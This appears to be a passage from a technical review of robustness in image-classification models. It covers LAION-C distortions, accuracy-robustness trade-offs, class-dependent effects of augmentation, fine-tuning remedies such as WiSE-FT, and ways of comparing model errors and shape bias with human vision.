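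Seeing corruptions in web data is also not enough to make a model robust to them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a fairly small CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images had an average failure rate of 37.5% on ImageNet-C, hardly better than the 39.3% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A larger model, EVA02-CLIP, failed on 15.4%. (These rates are lower than the error rates in earlier sections, presumably because they count only images that the model classifies correctly without the corruption.) Both CLIP models trained on about two billion images, so the difference between them must come mostly from something other than the amount of data, such as model size or training method.

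Newer results support the same conclusion. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how much editing an image changes the list of numbers a model produces for it. CLIP and DINOv2 models were generally not robust to common edits such as JPEG compression, even though many images on the web are JPEGs. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of VLMs on questions about pictures. Mild glass blur, one of ImageNet-C's original corruptions, lowered accuracy on one set of questions by about 8 points on average. Enlarging or warping the image sometimes lowered accuracy by as much as 34 points.

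### Six distortions for web-trained models

For LAION-C, Li and colleagues designed distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small photograph of similar color.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the color channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
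- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighboring squares much brighter or darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The team applied them to 273 ImageNet validation images in each of 16 categories, which gave 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models and ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the images. Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials, in which they looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The students practiced on different distortions so they would not get used to the ones in the test.

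The researchers checked in three ways whether LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. First, the search described above found LAION images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Second, the same models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. Third, the researchers measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

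None of this evidence proves that LAION-C's distortions are absent from the training data. The search showed only that ImageNet-C is familiar, and LAION-C could be hard because its distortions destroy information rather than because they are unfamiliar. Images resembling some of those distortions, such as photo mosaics and glitch art, also exist online. The FID result is the best evidence, but it supports only the claim that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C.

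### People and models on LAION-C

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Each student apparently saw only two distortions, so the best-person column combines scores from different people, each the best of about six. EVA and EVA02 are large vision transformers.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA (giant) | EVA02 (large) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
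| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
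| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

People clearly outperformed the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018, but here the best models do better overall. Their lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best models and the best people are within about 5 points of each other.

The results for shapes and stickers are weaker evidence of object recognition than they look. At full strength, these distortions hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues think that models use the background that is still visible. A patch of sky, for example, might be enough to choose "bird" from 16 options. They also suggest that EVA's training, which involved filling in hidden parts of images, prepared it for covered objects. If so, shapes and stickers were not entirely new to it. The evidence for this is mixed, since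 BEiT v2, which also trained on partly hidden images, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

The glitched images and vertical lines are better evidence of generalization, since they distort the object without covering it. EVA02 scored 78.2% and 58.2% on them, compared with about 20% for ResNet-50. More web data alone probably doesn't explain such gains. A mid-sized transformer pre-trained on ImageNet's 14 million labeled images averaged 47.1% on LAION-C, while one pre-trained on two billion LAION images averaged 36.4%. The second model also divided its images into coarser patches, so the data were not the only difference. Even the best models tended to fail on different images than people did.

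Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on over 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. The size of the gains on shapes and stickers is unclear because the published starting scores are inconsistent. After fine-tuning, the model beat the best person on all six distortions. Since training on the distortions helped so much, the original model had generalized to them only in part. Because the team trained on all six at once, we don't know whether training on one would help with another.

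GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published LAION-C scores for newer models, which may well do better.

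## What do the gains in robustness cost?

Training for robustness can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary images, and accuracy on a few classes may fall sharply even as the average rises. It can also make a model ignore changes that people notice. Fine-tuning can undo much of the robustness that pre-training provides. Known remedies recover part of these losses, and some need almost no extra computation.

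### Accuracy on ordinary images

Random augmentation can lower accuracy on clean images, as Gaussian noise did for Yin and colleagues, or raise it, as AutoAugment did. Adversarial training usually lowers it more. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

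Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some loss may be unavoidable. They invented a task in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

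Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. Each one is nearly useless alone, because its mean is 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and its standard deviation is 1. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, as if the label were the opposite. The averaging classifier is then almost always wrong. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so the attack can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

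No classifier can do well on both measures here. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% under attack. This is because the attack makes an input whose strong feature is right look just like an unattacked input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unattacked inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a 1% error rate must get at least four fifths of them right. It gives the same answers to the attacked inputs, where those answers are wrong.

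More training data would not help in this task, but researchers dispute whether real images are like it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because the altered input is more likely to belong to the other class. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore arguably right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, since images from different classes are rarely close together in the standard test sets.

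Raghunathan and colleagues add that people are both accurate and robust to changes they can't see, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, adversarial training removes some accuracy that people never had.

### When correct labels raise the error

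Raghunathan and colleagues blame limited data instead. They show that adding examples can raise the error on ordinary inputs even if every added label is correct. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of three features, with true weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training example has features (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit this example, and a common training rule picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1), which gets only the first weight wrong.

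If we now add an example with features (1, 1, 0) and its correct target, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong. If the first feature has a mean square of 1 in the test data and the second has a mean square of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

The harm disappears once the examples are varied enough to determine all the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more labeled images. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, especially on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full datasets. These results are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear that more labeled data alone would close the gap.

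Raghunathan and colleagues studied a remedy called robust self-training, which uses unlabeled images. An ordinary model first labels these images, and a second model then trains adversarially on them together with the original data. They prove that, for linear regression without noise in the targets, the second model's ordinary error is never higher than the first's. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabeled images. TRADES, in the table below, is a variant of adversarial training.

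| Training method | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard, with the unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with the unlabeled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training recovered more than half of the 7.9 points lost to adversarial training. But the unlabeled images also helped the standard network, which was still 4.6 points ahead. These figures are from 2020, so newer methods may have narrowed the gap further.

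Adversarial training also takes more computation, because it searches for a new worst-case change at every training step. A search with ten steps needs about ten additional passes through the network, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Real datasets contain some wrong labels, and augmentation attaches them to altered copies as well. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, derive how large a share of wrong labels, $\eta$, training can tolerate if its error is to stay below a chosen level $\varepsilon$:

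$$\text{without augmentation: } \eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\Delta_y} \qquad\qquad \text{with augmentation: } \eta < \frac{\varepsilon-\sigma\Delta_x}{\sigma\Delta_y}$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how quickly the loss can change, $\Delta_y$ is the average distance between the recorded and true labels, and $\Delta_x$ is the average distance between an image and its altered copy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\sigma = \Delta_y = 1$, training tolerates up to 20% wrong labels. An augmentation with $\Delta_x = 0.05$ lowers that limit to 15%.

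Zheng and Teng's analysis doesn't establish their conclusion that the risks of augmentation under label noise may outweigh its benefits. Their formulas come from upper bounds on the error, and a looser bound doesn't imply a larger error. $\Delta_x$ also counts every change as harmful. Mirroring a photograph of a retriever, for example, changes most of its pixels but leaves the label correct.

They also offer a test for when augmentation makes label noise worse, but its condition can never hold. It requires two average distances between predictions to differ by at least $2v$, where $v$ is the largest possible prediction. Since predictions lie between 0 and $v$, each average distance is also between 0 and $v$, so the two can differ by at most $v$.

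Zheng and Teng ran no experiments of their own, but they cite experiments from 2022 in which augmentation helped substantially against some kinds of label noise, even when 80% of the labels were wrong. When the errors depended on what the image showed, augmentation helped little and sometimes did harm. The kind of labeling error therefore seems to matter more than the general formula suggests.

### Classes that lose while the average rises

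Even when the labels are correct, an augmentation may suit some classes better than others. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) studied random cropping, which cuts out part of a training image and enlarges it. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with crops that kept as little as 8% of the picture, and averaged the results over 20 networks. Cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%.

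The harm can carry over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues took a network pre-trained with random crops and trained only a new last layer to recognize 10,000 species. Its accuracy on one species was 30%, compared with 70% for a network pre-trained without random crops. They found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also had uneven effects across classes, so the problem is not specific to augmentation.

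Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trace much of the harm to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". After training on enough such crops, the network classifies photographs of wheels as "car". This lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class, even though the misleading crops came from the "car" class.

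This suggests changing the augmentation for cars rather than for wheels. Balestriero and colleagues had instead tried removing random crops from the classes that lost accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues compared that approach with milder crops for the 50 classes that attracted the most additional wrong answers.

| Training crops | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
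| Mild (at least 60% of the image) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong (at least 8% of the image) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Strong, but none for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Strong, but milder for classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Strong cropping raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered it by 5.2 points on the 50 most harmed classes. Removing the crops from the harmed classes made their accuracy much worse. A change targeted at particular classes recovered almost half of the loss and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points, but identifying those classes requires training at least one more network with milder augmentation.

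Some of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which are practically indistinguishable, and changing the crops mainly changes which of the two a network predicts. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore rescored the networks with labels that list every correct answer for an image. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. On barn spiders, the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy.

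Some of the remaining losses are real mistakes. In the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and another 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow. Here augmentation raises average accuracy but adds errors that people would rarely make, such as confusing a towel with a pillow.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that methods that blend training images, such as Mixup, also affect classes unevenly. According to the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022), adversarial training also produces unequal accuracy across classes, and giving some classes more weight to correct this reduces overall performance. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that made the effects of data augmentation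 less uneven in tests on five datasets.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A model should give the same answer to a changed image only if the right answer is still the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. A model that is too invariant still labels it a 3.

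The problem arises because adversarial training measures a change by how much it alters the pixels, which corresponds poorly to how much it alters what people see. Suppose a well-chosen change of size 4 turns the 3 into a 5, while a gray background of size 6 leaves it a clear 3. If training covers only changes smaller than 4, the model may fail on the gray background. If training covers changes up to size 6, it teaches the model to label the 5 as a 3. No single limit avoids both errors. A better measure of distance could avoid them, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always matches human perception is as hard as solving the recognition task itself.

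They tested this on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An automated method moved 100 digits toward similar images of other digits, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labeled digits from these sets. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit. The automated method succeeded on 37% of its images and the manual one on 88%.

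A mathematical proof guarantees that one of the models keeps the original label for 87% of the test images under any change within this limit. The model gave the original label for 96% of the automated examples, but it agreed with the human labelers on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the image is changed.

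On MNIST images that had been altered to show a different digit, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3, a network with standard training agreed with people 33% of the time, while an adversarially trained one never did. The more robust a model was to large changes, the more often it missed a change of digit. MNIST's own test images don't reveal this failure because they contain few digits like the altered ones, so a model can rely on crude features. One such feature is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large changes.

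Augmentation partly helps with this problem. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the models agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than a standard network. Augmentation can also cause the problem if it changes an image's correct label, as with the recolored bird in AugMix.

A limit of 0.4 per pixel is very large, and in 2020 nobody could train models to withstand changes that large in photographs. The effect is probably weaker at the much smaller limits that researchers use for photographs. Even on MNIST, though, models trained with limits below 0.1 missed more changes from one digit to another than a standard network did, so their higher robustness scores came with less agreement with people.

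### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a pre-trained model less robust. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared it with linear probing, which keeps the pre-trained network fixed and trains only a new last layer. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning was on average more accurate than linear probing on images like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted images (59% against 66%).

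For example, suppose a pre-trained network computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and a last layer multiplies it by $v$. The correct output for the new task is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, but $x_2$ is zero in all the fine-tuning data. Linear probing changes only $v$ and sets it to 2, which gives the correct output for every input.

Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2, which happens at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. Since $x_2$ is always zero in the fine-tuning data, $b_2$ stays at 1. The model fits that data perfectly, but its output for $x_2$ is $1.25x_2$ instead of $2x_2$. An unchanged weight preserved what pre-training had learned in the linear model of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, but here it causes an error because the last layer has adapted to features that did change.

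Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't solve the problem in this theory. Kumar and colleagues suggest probing first and then fine-tuning. In the example, probing gives $v = 2$, so fine-tuning has no error left to correct and doesn't change the features. In their experiments, this method was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data and 1 point more accurate on unshifted data. Probing first adds little computation.

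The advice applies mainly when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. With weaker features or a very small shift, ordinary fine-tuning could beat probing on the shifted data too. Probing can also slightly reduce accuracy on shifted images, as Radford and colleagues saw after training a classifier on CLIP's features. The features had not changed, so the classifier had probably learned patterns that hold only in ImageNet.

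*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a remedy called WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ contains the weights of the zero-shot model, $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned model, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a common setting, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more computation to run. It was more accurate under distribution shift than the fine-tuned model and remained accurate on the fine-tuning task.

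Averaging $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. The method needs a starting model that can already do the task, so for networks without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) used a linear-probed model as the starting point.

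Better fine-tuning can recover more than averaging does. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) trained a model to imitate the averaged one during fine-tuning. This clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with partly masked images did better still, especially on shifted data.

Averaging weights also helps with a related problem in language models. As a model trains on worked solutions to mathematics problems, its first answer improves but its answers become less varied, so repeated attempts are less useful. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights from early and late in this training. The averaged model was more likely to solve a competition problem in at least one of several attempts. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher first-attempt accuracy with less data.

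## How can one tell whether a model errs as people do?

Researchers usually show people and the model the same images and calculate their error consistency, but this score is easy to misread. A model that is more accurate than people scores low partly because the formula limits the score when accuracies differ, and most experiments are too small to rank models. Other measures compare the wrong answers or the features behind the decisions. The results also depend on how long people look at the images and what they know beforehand.

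### Error consistency

Two observers who are right most of the time will often agree even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from independent observers. They count only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the two accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, independent observers are both right with probability $p_1p_2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so the expected agreement is

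$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong. Kappa is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if their errors overlap less than that.

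Suppose a person and a model each label 100 pictures of dogs with 80% accuracy, and on 84 of them they are either both right or both wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Each got 20 pictures wrong, and 12 of these were the same pictures, which is halfway between the 4 expected by chance and the maximum of 20.

Now suppose the model is 95% accurate and the person is still at 80%. The expected agreement is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. The best possible match is for all five of the model's failures to be among the person's 20. They would then agree on 85 pictures, and kappa would be 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. The model in this example never fails where the person succeeds, yet it scores lower than the one before. In general, agreement can't exceed $1-|p_1-p_2|$, so the limit on kappa is

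$$\kappa_{\max} = 1-\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

If the model makes no mistakes and the person makes at least one, kappa is zero. If neither makes any, kappa is undefined.

A low kappa between a person and a better-than-human model is therefore weak evidence that the model works differently from people. Kappa between two people can go higher because their accuracies are usually similar.

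A high kappa doesn't prove a shared method either. Two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps, and some pictures may be so blurred that any observer would fail on them. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They also recommend showing the images to each person in a different random order. Otherwise people might fail on the same late images because they were all tired by then.

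### Copied answers and confidence intervals

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. If a model copied a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and answered independently on the rest, kappa would equal the share copied, provided the two had the same accuracy. In the first example, copying on 50 pictures would produce 10 shared failures and chance would add 2 from the other 50, for a total of 12.

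When the accuracies differ, kappa equals the share copied times a correction factor. The factor disappears if people are right on exactly half of the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for 50% human accuracy when comparing models of different accuracy with people. Kappa is then easier to interpret, but it still has an upper limit. With a person at 50% and a model at 95%, it can't exceed 0.1.

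They also used bootstrapping to measure how uncertain published kappas are. This method draws a new set of trials at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates kappa. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of plausible values. In simulations with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential 2021 comparison of 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image.

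Klein and colleagues reanalyzed that comparison and still found that people agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behavior, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency. A small difference in kappa between two models is therefore usually not enough to call one more human-like. The intervals don't correct for differences in accuracy, so those differences may still explain part of the gap between people and models.

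For new experiments, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and images on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. This standard is a compromise with what people can reasonably do in a laboratory, and most existing human data do not meet it.

### The same wrong answer

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers are given. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) give the example of two classifiers with almost the same accuracy, one of which labels bears as cats and the other as books. Both could have the same kappa with a person, although most people would find the first mistake much easier to understand. The researchers compare this to a multiple-choice exam, in which two students who consistently pick the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous.

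Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong and calculates kappa for the labels they chose:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{a_{\mathrm{obs}}-a_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-a_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Among these images, $a_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share on which both chose the same wrong label, and $a_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each observer uses each label. In the first example, the person and the model shared 12 failures. If each answered "cat" on six of these and "bear" on the other six, they would be expected to match on half of them by chance. If they actually matched on 10, misclassification agreement would be (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.67. Error consistency would be 0.5 regardless of how many of those answers matched.

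The measure uses few images, only 12 out of 100 here, so it probably needs even more trials than error consistency does. It is also useless for questions with two options, because two wrong answers are then always the same.

Xu and colleagues also propose class-level error similarity, which compares how each observer's mistakes are distributed over the wrong labels for each true class. The observers don't need to have seen the same images, because the measure requires only a table of how often each class received each label. Researchers can therefore apply it to old experiments for which only that table was published. However, it can't detect whether two observers mislabel the same images.

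### Similarity judgments and diagnostic regions

Some tests look for human-like processing without using errors. In the odd-one-out task, people see pictures of three different objects and choose the one that fits least well with the others. The THINGS dataset contains 4.70 million such choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 images. Researchers compare the lists of numbers a model produces for the three images and count the image outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) notes that the task doesn't require people to interpret a rating scale in the same way.

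*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the task has no correct answer and that people differ on the same three images, so no model can match more than about 67% of the choices. Guessing would match a third, which puts a score of 50% about halfway between chance and that ceiling. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), the choices also mostly reflect broad categories, such as animals and tools, because the images in each trio were picked at random and usually have little in common. The task can show that a model groups objects as people do, but not much about whether it would confuse two breeds of dog.

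Another approach is to ask which parts of an image people use. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced an online game called ClickMe, in which a player sees a photograph with its category and paints over the most informative parts. A neural network sees only the painted regions, enlarged to roughly double their size, and the round ends when it recognizes the object or after seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps.

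ClickMe players might have painted whatever helped the network, so Linsley and colleagues tested the maps on 120 other people, who had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal. These people needed only the 6% of pixels that ClickMe ranked as most important to reach their best accuracy. When the pixels were instead ranked by how much attention they attract during free viewing, people needed the whole image. The ClickMe maps therefore mark regions that are sufficient for human recognition. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) reports that the maps favor the object over its surroundings, and especially the object's front or face.

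Researchers still use these maps. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares them with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a model's output. A good match shows that the model depends on the same regions as people do, but it could still misclassify the image, for instance by labeling a retriever a bear based on its face.

### The cue-conflict test

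The best-known test of what models rely on is a measure of shape bias. Geirhos and Michaelis had found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and outlines, but networks trained on photographs had never seen such images. To make more natural-looking test pictures, they used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, all of which the networks had classified correctly before they were combined.

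People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories. They were asked which category they saw and told there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50.

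These numbers have had a lot of influence, but later work has found problems on both the human and the machine side. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three:

- The texture often brings color and pieces of shape with it. A "clock" texture, for instance, can contain recognizable parts of clocks.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives networks more evidence for it.
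- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues tested what happens when one kind of information is missing, rather than when kinds of information conflict. They edited 800 photographs and had 20 people classify them by clicking on written category names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and a ResNet-50 with basic training kept.

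| What the edit suppresses | How | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of patches | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid of patches | 76.3% | 27.6% |
| Texture | Smoothing that preserves edges | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Color | Converting to grayscale | 99.9% | 92.4% |

When small patches of the images were shuffled, the network lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Shuffling them leaves texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this dependence.

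Their title overstates the results in the table. Smoothing away texture reduced the network's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%, so the network depended on texture much more than people did. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches, which may themselves confuse a network, and the researchers acknowledge that no edit removes one feature completely. The results show that "texture bias" is a poor description of what this network relied on, but also that it relied on different features from people.

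### Shape and texture measured separately

A ratio like shape bias can also hide how well a model uses either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a model has become worse at recognizing textures. Low recognition rates are realistic, since networks that could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the choice to a few labels raises these figures, but it can count a model as correct when its first choice among all the labels was wrong.

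Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for groups of raters, was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People can't easily choose a texture they don't recognize, so the human shape bias of 95.9% may be partly due to unclear textures rather than a preference for shape.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglasses, are recognizable by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, by texture. Agreement between people was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures. A model's score on each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label among all the model's answers. A correct label in first place counts as 1 and one in second place as 0.5.

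This solves the problem with the ratio, but because the two cues no longer compete within an image, the test measures how well a model can use each cue, not which one it prefers when they disagree. The researchers also validated the test partly by checking that training methods had the expected effects, which is weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed texture as a cue. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same square pieces. For example, sixteen pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two animals. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model identifies both animals correctly. With nine possible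 animals, guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs.

Models might solve the task using only the edges where two pieces meet. To check this, Doshi and colleagues tested networks that can only use small patches of an image, at most 33 pixels wide. These networks recognized up to 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but solved at most 5.5% of the pairs, so local clues were not enough. People did the same task after seeing each picture for 750 milliseconds, and the best models came close to their score.

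The results support the criticisms of shape bias. Across 86 models, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the configural score, and training methods that raised shape bias barely changed the configural score. Removing the texture from just the background of cue-conflict images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on Stylized-ImageNet did, which fits the second objection by Burgert and colleagues. The anagram test is also limited, since it covers only nine animals and all its images come from one image generator. Like the other shape tests, it measures whether a model can use a cue that people use, but it doesn't measure whether the model fails on the same pictures as people do.

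### Distortions graded by human difficulty

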